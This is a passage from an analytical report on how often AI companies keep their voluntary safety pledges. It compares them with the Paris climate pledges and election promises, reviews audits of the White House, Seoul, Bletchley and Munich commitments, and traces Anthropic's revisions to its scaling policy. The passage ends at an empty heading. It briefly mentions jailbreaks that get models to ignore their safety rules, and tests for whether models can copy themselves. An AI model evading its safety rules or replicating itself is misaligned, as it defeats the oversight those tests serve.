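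Supporters of AI governance could easily be in the economist's position. A person who overestimates how readily companies give in to public pressure may, for that reason, both favor voluntary agreements and overpredict compliance with them.

### Climate experts and the Paris pledges

The 2015 Paris Agreement resembles AI commitments more than an election does. Each country sets its own target for cutting emissions, and the agreement has no penalties for missing it. In a 2022 study, Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg asked people who work on climate policy whether they expected countries to honor these pledges. The OECD report *The Paris Agreement at Ten Years* calls the study the largest systematic effort to learn what experts directly involved in the negotiations and the science think.

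The researchers surveyed 829 experts from more than 150 countries between September 2020 and January 2021. Of these, 599 had represented governments at the annual UN climate conferences, and 230 were scientists who had written or reviewed reports for the UN's climate science panel. The experts rated how confident they were that their home country would fulfill its pledge, from 1 ("not confident at all") to 5 ("very confident"). They did the same for eight other countries important to the climate and for the European Union. They also rated how ambitious each pledge was, given the country's economic strength.

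Nearly everyone in this group had spent years on international climate cooperation, and most of them presumably wanted it to succeed, but they still doubted some countries' pledges. UC San Diego's *Will Paris Succeed?* reports that they rated Europe's pledges the most credible, followed by those of China, Australia, South Africa and India, with the United States and Brazil last. Experts from North America were the most pessimistic about their own countries.

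Government negotiators were much more confident than scientists that their own countries would comply, especially in wealthy countries. The difference shrank and often disappeared when the two groups rated other countries. Victor and colleagues think this is because negotiators know what their own governments can do, but the same pattern could appear if negotiators were defending pledges they had helped to write. In *Success of the Paris Agreement*, a commentary for Brookings, the research team acknowledges that such experts are often overconfident and may have reasons to overstate their own country's credibility. The team promised them anonymity to limit this. The survey can't show which explanation is right, because it did not measure how much anyone wanted a pledge to succeed or compare the ratings with outcomes. But it does count against the idea that caring about a cause is enough to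 make people hopeful, since the scientists had devoted much of their work to climate change and were less hopeful than the negotiators.

### Were the bolder pledges really more credible?

The researchers' main finding was that the experts rated countries with bolder pledges as more likely to keep them. Political scientists had often feared the opposite, since a government that faces no penalty can promise anything. But the same experts rated both boldness and credibility. Someone who thinks well of a government may rate its pledge highly on both, which would create a correlation even if the two were unrelated.

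The researchers also used an independent measure of ambition, which compared each pledge with what the country would have to do to help keep warming to 1.5 °C. On this measure, more ambitious pledges were less credible. Both results can be correct, because a pledge may be ambitious given a country's politics and still fall far short of what the 1.5 °C goal requires. But the survey doesn't prove that ambitious pledges are more likely to be kept.

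The OECD describes a laboratory experiment by Del Ponte and colleagues in which people could join voluntary agreements to cut emissions. Most participants joined and kept their word, but they promised so little that emissions barely fell. High compliance can therefore mean that people promised only what they would have done anyway.

### The ratings and what countries did

The climate ratings are hard to score. A confidence of 4 out of 5 isn't a probability, so it has no signed error, and many of the targets aren't due until 2030. The OECD reports that the ratings do not correlate strongly with those of Climate Action Tracker, which assesses countries' climate policies, or with how many climate laws a country has. It takes this as a sign that experts add information that such indicators lack. That may be right, but the same result could also mean that the experts' ratings were poor.

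The records of individual countries are only weak evidence of whether the experts were right. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the Paris Agreement, which is consistent with the experts' low opinion of American credibility. UC San Diego's article said that China was on track to meet its goals, partly because of its economic downturn. If so, an expert could have been right about China without understanding its climate policy. Similarly, a forecaster could correctly predict that an AI company will delay a risky model, even if the real reason for the delay is a shortage of chips.

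Even a perfect ranking wouldn't show whether the experts were too hopeful overall. They could correctly rate Europe above the United States and still have too much confidence in both. Some evidence suggests that climate scientists aren't especially optimistic in general. In a 2024 survey by Wynes and colleagues, 86% of 211 UN climate report authors expected warming to exceed 2 °C by 2100. But this is a forecast about the climate, and warming could pass 2 °C even if countries keep all their current pledges, because the pledges may be too weak.

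Scholars who study international relations were skeptical even earlier. Good Authority's *In two graphs, here’s what experts think* (2015) reports surveys about the 2014 climate accord between the United States and China. Majorities of both American scholars and the American public expected China to miss its goals, and the scholars were more pessimistic. Both groups had more faith in the United States, and a slight majority of the public expected it to comply. The scholars may have been less attached to the accord than climate negotiators were, so their doubts don't show how its strongest supporters would have answered. Still, the surveys suggest that knowing more about international agreements can make people trust them less.

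### Voters who expect broken promises

General distrust of politicians' promises is common. If hope reliably raised expectations of compliance, people should believe at least the politicians they vote for. A 2016 manuscript by Thomson, Royed and colleagues cites an international survey that asked whether elected politicians try to keep their promises. In 31 of the 33 countries surveyed, more people disagreed than agreed. Yet the published version, *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017), studied over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries and found that governing parties at least partly kept a clear majority of theirs.

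In the manuscript, the researchers defined a pledge as a commitment to one specific action or outcome that somebody could later check. A statement beginning with "We support" counted if what followed was definite, but a firm promise that the government would show "respect for families" did not, because nobody could test it. By this standard, the AI companies' statement that they "will aim to" have a board committee meet by January 31 could qualify, and a researcher would check whether the committee met rather than whether the companies tried.

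Nine researchers tested the definition on part of a Canadian party's 2008 manifesto. On average, each pair agreed on 74% of the 99 statements that at least one of the nine had called a pledge. Judging whether a party had kept a pledge was easier. Seven researchers sorted 40 pledges into fully, partially or not fulfilled, and each pair agreed 93% of the time on average. But all seven worked from evidence that a specialist on the country had already collected, so this test doesn't show whether different specialists would have found the same evidence.

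The manuscript covers 18,743 pledges, of which 8,547 came from parties that went on to govern. The table gives the main results. A pledge counts as partly kept if the party acted in the promised direction but fell short, for example by cutting a tax from 25% to 23% after promising to cut it to 20%.

| Pledges by governing parties | Number of pledges | At least partly kept |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 countries | 8,547 | 59% |
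| United Kingdom, single-party majority governments | 575 | 86% |
| Sweden, single-party minority governments | 129 | 87% |
| Sweden, majority coalition | 135 | 68% |
| Pledges to keep things as they are, all countries | 755 | 89% |
| All other pledges, all countries | 7,792 | 56% |

The odds that a party in a coalition kept a pledge to change something were about a third of those for a party that governed alone with a majority. Within coalitions, the prime minister's party had 85% higher odds than its partners. Parties also face obstacles outside the government. *Promises Made, Promises Kept?* (Thomson and Schneider, 2026) gives the example of a British prime minister who vowed to cut net migration to the "tens of thousands". EU rules on free movement, demand for migrant workers and global shocks kept the numbers high.

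Thomson and Brandenburg (2018), in *Trust and citizens’ evaluations of promise keeping*, note that researchers typically find that British governing parties keep more than 70% of their pledges, while only a minority of British people think their politicians try to keep their promises. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the survey asked about politicians' intentions rather than how many pledges would be kept. A voter might also call the tax cut to 23% a broken promise, while the researchers would count it as partly kept. Naurin interviewed Swedish citizens in depth and found that they judged promises by their own circumstances, so if they noticed no difference in their lives, they did not think the party had kept its promise.

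Voters do much better when they judge particular promises. *Expanding retrospective voting to pledges* cites several studies in which citizens' views of specific pledges matched what governments had done. Those citizens were judging the past, which is easier than forecasting. Even so, a person who agrees that "AI companies never keep their promises" might forecast sensibly whether a particular company will keep a particular promise by a given date. Researchers who asked only about AI companies in general would mistake dislike of the industry for a forecast.

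### Companies that face no election

The 59% figure is of little use as a starting estimate for whether an AI company will keep a promise, because parties and AI companies face such different pressures. Ntounias, Schneider and Thomson report that voters punish governing parties that break their promises, but no electorate can remove an AI company's managers for missing an auditor deadline. Customers could leave, but they may care more about the product's quality and price than about its maker's safety pledges.

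Competition can make a promise more expensive to keep after a company has made it. If one company postpones a model to finish its safety tests, a rival that skips them can take its customers within weeks. Governments face a similar problem with climate pledges, because a country that cuts its emissions bears the costs while everyone shares the benefits. The Paris Agreement is therefore the better comparison for promises that slow a company down. But companies can revise their policies more quickly than a country can rebuild its energy supply, so confidence in a company's pledge may become outdated sooner.

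Companies need fewer approvals than most governments to carry out a promise. Nvidia, for example, can hire an auditor without asking a coalition partner or passing a law. For an inexpensive promise that a company can carry out alone, a forecaster might reasonably expect a record closer to that of single-party governments than to that of coalitions. The 89% for pledges to keep things as they are suggests that promises to continue an existing practice are more likely to be kept than promises to start a new one, although competition could weaken even promises to continue.

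People who study party pledges can consult laws, budgets and official statistics. Much of what AI companies promise happens inside the company, where outsiders often have to rely on the company's own account. This lack of checking could make companies less careful about keeping promises and also hide broken ones from anyone trying to count them. Vague wording also makes broken promises harder to identify. Ntounias and colleagues found that parties use ambiguous statements to avoid punishment, since voters are unlikely to see a broken promise in a statement that fits many policies. A company worried about its reputation has the same incentive to be vague.

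The climate survey suggests which forecasters of AI commitments may be too hopeful. Officials and company staff who negotiated a pledge resemble the climate negotiators, who had the most faith in their own governments. Independent safety researchers resemble the climate scientists, who cared about the result but had less faith in it. If closeness to a pledge matters more than commitment to the cause, company staff should have more confidence than outside researchers in their own employer's promises, but about the same confidence in its rivals' promises.

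## Pledges to governments and at summits, and how many were kept

To judge whether forecasters expect too much of AI companies, we need to know how often the companies keep their promises. Researchers and journalists have checked four sets of promises made since 2023: to the White House, at the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, and at a security conference in Munich. In the most thorough check, researchers found evidence that companies had kept about half of their promises, but counting more strictly or loosely would change that figure by dozens of percentage points.

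Companies often keep a promise only in part, sometimes by following its wording but not its purpose. In 2023, AI companies promised the White House to set up bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that the programs at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to ignore its safety rules. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed the companies, told Transformer that even such a program "arguably complies with the commitment" because the wording was so vague.

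A company can also keep a promise late. Elon Musk's company xAI had until February 2025 to publish a safety framework. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI published a draft that month, made up mostly of placeholders, and a more complete version in August.

Some companies may keep a promise without telling anyone. For example, a company that protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) has good reason not to describe how. Other promises apply only in situations that never arise. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a threshold. If a company's models have never come near the threshold, it has neither kept nor broken that promise.

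### One late report, several verdicts

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on March 25, 2025, without a safety report. It had promised the White House in 2023 to publish a report on every major new model more powerful than the state of the art, and Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) judged that this model was almost certainly covered. In Seoul, Google had also promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. According to TIME, Google published a model card, the document in which it usually describes its safety tests, 22 days after the release. The eight-page card had only a brief section on safety. Google added details of specific tests on April 28.

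Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that sixty British lawmakers had signed an open letter accusing Google of violating its commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them. One of its product directors had earlier said that the model's release was "experimental" and that a model card would follow at the full launch, although Google had already opened the model to all free users.

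| Rule for counting the promise as kept | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Google published a safety report on the day of release | Broken |
| Google published some report within 30 days | Kept, with eight days to spare |
| Google published details of specific tests within 30 days | Broken, by four days |
| Google published those details eventually | Kept |
| The promise applies only once a model leaves its experimental stage | Not yet due on March 25 |
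| Google tested the model, whether or not it published the results | Kept, by Google's account |

The 30-day limit is invented, and a limit of 35 days would reverse the third verdict. A forecaster who gave Google an 80% chance of keeping its promise would have a signed error of −0.2 under the rules that count the promise as kept and +0.8 under those that count it as broken.

The choice of rule also affects how companies compare. TIME noted that OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after launch, and that by late August 2025 xAI had published none for Grok 4, which it had released in July. If a report is due on the day of release, Google, OpenAI and xAI all broke their promises. If it only has to come out eventually, Google and OpenAI kept theirs and xAI had not yet done so.

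### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of AI promises so far. Seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models, study risks to society and help with problems such as climate change.

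The researchers divided these commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For every company and indicator, they searched what the company itself had published by December 31, 2024, and gave a 1 if they found sufficient evidence and a 0 if they did not. Two researchers separately assigned all 480 scores and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team discussed the rest. About half the scores were 1s, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, which makes the 76% less impressive than it sounds. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on vague wording. For example, it is hard to say what a company must do to "protect children".

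On average, the companies scored 53.3%, or 256 of 480 possible points. Wang and colleagues report this figure in the results of their conference paper, and it matches the published table of scores. They give 54% in the paper's abstract and 52% in the abstract on the proceedings' website.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only about five months before the cutoff. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The results section gives this average as 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, which has the full three points in the table but is listed in the text among the companies that scored zero. Without those points, the average is 17%.

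The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. The July group had two more months to comply, but both groups had more than 15 months, so the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Six of the July signers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, and averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. Some September signers develop few models of their own, so the promise to guard model weights barely applies to them, but they still scored zero on it because they did not document that they kept it.

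This makes 53% a poor forecast for any particular company. OpenAI and Apple had very different records of keeping their promises, even though they had signed much the same text.

### When silence counts as failure

Wang and colleagues gave companies no credit for anything they did in private. Apart from committing to publish reports, the companies had never promised to make their efforts public, so many of the zeros may belong to companies that kept their promises. The scores are best read as a lower bound on what the companies did. The researchers accept that too much openness about security could weaken it. But they point out that at least one company had documented each of the security measures, so the others could probably disclose more.

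Some of the scoring was generous, though. Anthropic received all four points for marking AI-generated audio and images because it doesn't make audio or image models. Largely for this reason, the average for that commitment was 92%, the highest of the eight. Without that commitment, the overall average would have been about 47%. The researchers also accepted companies' accounts of themselves, and gave credit for a helpful step even when the company also did something that undermined it. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. So the lower bound holds only if the companies' documents are accurate and these allowances are fair.

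The share of promises kept differs from the 53% score and depends on how much of each promise a company must have documented. Each company made eight promises, 128 in all. If a promise counts as kept only when the company documented every part of it, the companies kept 23 (18%), 14 of which were about marking audio and images. If documenting any part is enough, they kept 97 (76%). Both counts treat Palantir's security score as zero. A forecaster who gave every promise a 75% chance would have been far too optimistic under the strict rule, with an average signed error of +0.57, but would have had an average error of almost zero under the lenient rule.

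This also explains why observers could disagree about the same companies. In mid-2024, Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, though often weakly, which is close to the lenient count. But the two checks agree on some details. Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger the commitments name. Wang and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented tests for all the listed risks.

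### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

The main promise from the Seoul summit is easier to check, because it had a deadline and produced a public document. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there in May 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) listed 20 signers by February 7, 2025. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, the companies had to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the AI summit in France in February 2025. In it, they had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain what they would do if a model reached them.

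When the deadline arrived, the Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, found that 10 of the 16 original signers had not fulfilled every component of the commitments. It credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, among others, with addressing serious risks in their frameworks, such as the misuse of AI for biological weapons, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

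Compliance looked better ten months later, in December 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of published frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which by then included 12 of the 20 signers. Of the other eight, six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

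Ten of the 12 frameworks in METR's count came from the original 16 signers. The Midas Project had found that 10 of those 16 companies fell short, but the two counts are compatible because they measured different things at different times. The Midas Project assessed whether companies had fulfilled everything by the deadline. METR recorded only whether a framework existed, and says that listing one does not endorse its contents. The companies had also had ten more months by then, which xAI, for example, used to replace its placeholders.

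METR's count becomes less flattering when the contents matter. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records what each framework includes.

| What the company had published by December 2025 | Signers | Share of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | 12 | 60% |
| A framework that sets capability thresholds | 9 | 45% |
| A framework with thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment | 6 | 30% |

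The six companies in the last row are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. By the Midas Project's count, six companies also fulfilled everything, but it used its own criteria, so they may not be the same six. All of these figures cover what companies wrote, not whether they then followed their own frameworks. A company can also withdraw a promise after keeping it for a while, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

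The count of 12 seems to be the latest that covers all 20 signers. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues still used it in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026), a paper for a June 2026 conference, and wrote that eight signers had failed to honor their commitment. The eight include all three Chinese signers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since published fuller frameworks. All five were already among the 12, so their updates don't raise the total.

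Later counts will be harder to interpret, because publishing a framework is no longer purely voluntary. Since January 1, 2026, a California law has required every large developer of the most advanced models to publish a framework and follow it, and a similar New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Future of Life Institute links the recent updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. If Mistral published its first framework next year, it would be hard to tell whether it was keeping the promise it made in Seoul or obeying a law. December 2025 is a convenient place to stop counting because California's law was not yet in force, although companies already knew it was coming.

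### What companies agreed to at Bletchley

It is unclear what the companies promised at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that governments and companies had agreed to test new models together before release. News reports treated this as a firm arrangement. For example, Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* reported that the companies had agreed to let government agencies test their next models before and after deployment.

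The official documents are much vaguer. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, the leaders and companies "recognised the importance" of bringing together governments and AI developers. The UK government also announced an agreement that governments should help ensure that outsiders test the most advanced models. Neither statement obliges a company to hand over a model by any date. In 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* described the agreement as one to "collaborate on safety evaluations". The list of companies also varies, since xAI is in the chair's statement but not in Pinsent Masons' article.

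In February 2024, Politico's *Rishi bides his time on AI* (2024) reported that the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body set up to test advanced models, said it had started testing models before deployment. That spring, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute access to its models before release, while OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before deployment "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to go through burdensome procedures in every country and said that their main relationship was with the American institute.

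By the spring of 2024, one of these four companies had done what Sunak announced, but none could have broken the promise as worded in the chair's statement. Outsiders also can't easily check which companies gave access to which models, because companies treat unreleased models as secret.

The record afterward was mixed. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements that gave the American institute access to their models, and Anthropic's agreement covered models before release. But Google told TIME that in 2025 it gave the British institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it. The year before, Google DeepMind had reportedly been the only company to give early access. A forecaster who assumed that a company would keep doing what it had done for earlier models would have been wrong about Google.

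### The Munich election accord

In February 2024, 27 AI companies and social media platforms signed an accord in Munich about deceptive AI content in elections. They made eight commitments, which included developing tools to identify such content, detecting it on their platforms and educating the public. A year later, the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, reviewed how well the signatories had kept them.

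The companies had three chances to report on their progress: a letter from US Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update on the accord's website that September and a request from the Brennan Center in December. According to the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 85% of the companies gave the senator some information, but fewer than half used either of the other two chances. Those that reported covered an average of 66.4% of the commitments. Only six companies reported all three times: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

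The 66.4% is the share of promises the companies mentioned, not a compliance rate. The Brennan Center accepted the companies' statements without verifying them. It rated each commitment as met, partly met or not met, and it rated many "partly met" because the companies had given few specifics. The social media platform X, for example, wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not describe anything they did.

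The Brennan Center gave Google's promise to educate the public two different ratings. In its update for the accord's website, Google wrote in general terms that it supported media literacy, and the center rated the promise partly met. In its reply to Senator Warner, Google described election information panels and a €25 million contribution to fact-checking and media literacy, and the center rated the promise met. The overall rating uses the better result, so companies that answered more often had more chances to score well.

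The Brennan Center also left out promises that made no sense for a company, whereas Wang and colleagues awarded the points for them. For example, it did not expect ARM, which designs computer processors, to have rules about deceptive election content. Leaving such promises out is fairer, because a company shouldn't raise the compliance rate by promising something it could not fail to do.

Reports that companies never submitted again accounted for many of the poor ratings, including 65.5% of the "not met" ratings in the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). Failing to report is more serious here than it was for most of the White House commitments, because one of the eight promises in Munich was to be transparent with the public. A company that reported nothing may have fought deceptive content as promised, but it did little to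 keep its promise of transparency.

### Which kinds of promise companies kept

The White House and Seoul commitments and the reports about Bletchley provide rough base rates for four types of promise: to publish something, to test models, to secure them and to share information. The table leaves out the Munich review, which shows what companies reported, not what they did. A White House promise counts as kept if the company had documented the step by the end of 2024, and the security figures exclude Palantir's disputed points.

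| Type | What companies promised | Kept | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Describe what a model can do | 16 of 16 (100%) | Wang and colleagues |
| Publish | Publish a safety framework | 12 of 20 (60%) | METR |
| Publish | Report the safety evaluations of a model | 5 of 16 (31%) | Wang and colleagues |
| Test | Have outside experts look for dangers | 8 of 16 (50%) | Wang and colleagues |
| Test | Have their own staff look for dangers | 7 of 16 (44%) | Wang and colleagues |
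| Test | Let the British government test models before release | 1 of 4 (25%) | Press reports, spring 2024 |
| Test | Test for every risk on the White House list | 2 of 16 (13%) | Wang and colleagues |
| Secure | Keep model weights in a secure environment | 4 of 16 (25%) | Wang and colleagues |
| Secure | Limit who can access the weights | 3 of 16 (19%) | Wang and colleagues |
| Secure | Run a program to detect threats from insiders | 1 of 16 (6%) | Wang and colleagues |
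| Share | Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 (100%) | Wang and colleagues |
| Share | Share non-public information with other companies | 9 of 16 (56%) | Wang and colleagues |
| Share | Share non-public information with governments | 2 of 16 (13%) | Wang and colleagues |

Companies kept promises to publish most often. Across all the White House indicators of each type, they documented 64% of the publishing they had promised, 53% of the sharing, 35% of the testing and 17% of the security measures. Without the easy point that every company received for joining a consortium run by the American AI Safety Institute, the figure for sharing falls to 38%, about the same as testing.

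How often companies kept their promises varies as much within each type of promise as between types. Every company described what its models can do, which also helps to sell them, but fewer than a third reported their safety evaluations. Every company joined a forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. A forecaster would therefore do better to consider how much a particular promise burdens the company than to rely on the average for its type.

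The ranking also partly reflects what outsiders can see. A company can't publish a report in secret, so a missing report is good evidence of a broken promise, and the 64% for publishing is probably close to the truth. But a company can easily protect its model weights without describing how, so a missing description is weak evidence, and the 17% for security could be far below what the companies really do.

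## Safety frameworks the companies wrote for themselves

A company can rewrite its own safety framework whenever its board agrees, unlike a pledge it signed with a government, so it can remove a promise from the framework without ever having broken that promise. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026, before ever having to pause under it. OpenAI, Google and xAI have also revised, delayed or dropped promises. But Anthropic and OpenAI have acted on some of theirs, and in 2026 both paused training without citing a framework that required it.

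### How an if-then commitment works

Most safety frameworks are built from if-then commitments. In each commitment, the company names a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would become dangerous, and a safeguard it must have by then. If a model reaches the threshold first, the company promises to wait until the safeguard is ready.

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model crosses one threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic must then protect the model against misuse and its weights against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. If these protections aren't ready, Anthropic can use temporary measures that work equally well. If it has none, it must withdraw the model or delete the weights. It must also pause the training of any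 equally capable model until the protections against theft are in place.

Nobody knows exactly when a model in training will cross a threshold, so Anthropic (2023) built a margin into the first version of the policy. It promised to test its models each time their effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute counts both the computing power used in training and improvements in training methods. Anthropic aimed to set the tests so that they would give a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided a warning would then be tested again before it reached that level. If a test gave a warning and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic promised to stop training and investigate.

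Anthropic makes nearly every decision in this process. Its staff design the tests, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Its board can change the policy.

Anyone forecasting a pause therefore has to estimate more than whether the company will keep its word. Suppose a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. To use invented figures, there might be a 60% chance that the promise is still in the policy by then, a 70% chance that the company accepts that the model has crossed the threshold, and an 80% chance that it then pauses. The chance of a pause would be 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34%, but a forecaster who considered only whether the company keeps its word would say 80%.

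The wording of the question matters too. If the company deletes its promise to pause before the promise takes effect, and then doesn't pause, the answer to both "Will it break its promise to pause?" and "Will it pause?" is no. A researcher who counted only broken promises would miss this case and overestimate the company's reliability.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed in bold type to pause scaling (making its models more capable) or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the required safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming a British government proposal, Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

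But Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on such changes, as long as the company published the new text before it took effect. Anthropic expected most changes to be incremental, such as adding a new safety level. It expected to loosen the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency.

That exception grew over time, as Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, describe.

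| Version | When Anthropic could go ahead without the safeguards |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and after consulting governments |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | If a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate |
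| 3.0 (February 2026) | In most cases. Anthropic promises to delay highly capable models only if it has a clear lead or if all its relevant rivals have strong safeguards |

From October 2024, Anthropic's pause commitment depended partly on what rivals did, although the company mentioned this only in a footnote. A forecaster who had read only the 2023 text would have missed the change.

Anthropic also changed smaller promises. In October 2024 it raised the maximum interval between full tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. It also dropped the sixfold margin, because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models that needed the current one. These explanations are reasonable, but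 a forecast that Anthropic would keep to the 2023 text would have been wrong on all three points.

### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic acted on its main if-then commitment on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and activated its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for the first time. These included tighter controls on the model's weights and filters that block requests for help with weapons.

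Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. Anthropic could no longer show this for Opus 4 and the weapons threshold, though it had not established that the model had crossed it. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who later led the rewrite of the policy, wrote in 2026 that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after a large randomized trial. Anthropic therefore accepted drawbacks, including complaints from customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, to guard against a danger it couldn't demonstrate. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models this hard to misuse without something very much like the policy.

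It is less clear whether Anthropic kept the security half of the commitment. On May 14, eight days before the release, it narrowed the standard it was about to apply. The earlier version explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded every employee who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that weapons misuse was more likely to come from large numbers of people getting around the filters. Karnofsky wrote that people had disagreed about whether the old standard covered such employees, and that stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available.

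Whether Anthropic kept its promise therefore depends on which version of the policy a forecaster used. Anthropic claimed to meet the standard in force on May 22. If the resolution criteria had specified the April version, a judge would have had to decide whether Anthropic could stop a technically skilled employee from stealing the model weights, and might well have decided that it could not.

The promise to define the next level's tests is also hard to classify. Anthropic dropped it about seven weeks before releasing Opus 4, which was presumably already in training. Anthropic had defined a higher threshold for weapons, but not the safeguards that a model above that threshold would need.

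### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026. In it, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep its models' risks at an acceptable level regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it has moved protection of model weights against hostile states to the industry recommendations.

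Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the one that paused loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

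Karnofsky's argument would apply even if the promise had cost Anthropic nothing commercially. A company that must pause once it declares a model dangerous has a strong reason not to declare it. Karnofsky reported feeling enormous pressure to find that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments. Removing the requirement to pause would make it easier to report risks honestly.

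The company may also have been unable to deliver the safeguards it promised. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would need protection against theft by states. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing, possibly for years, and didn't expect such a pause to alert anyone. For a long period, a company may be unable either to show that its models are safe or to convince outsiders that they are dangerous. If it paused then, people would probably think it was raising a false alarm, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire staff.

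Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, publish a roadmap of safety goals, and grade its own progress on those goals. It also promised to maintain the ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. Karnofsky expects difficult but achievable goals to motivate staff more than a standard that nobody thinks the company can meet.

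Williams and Freund first reacted badly to Anthropic dropping the promise but came to support it. If Anthropic kept the promise and then couldn't meet its safeguards, they reasoned, it could either pause and fall behind or use the exception for reckless rivals. Using the exception would tempt it to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They thought it better to drop the promise openly, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

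### Why critics call it a broken promise

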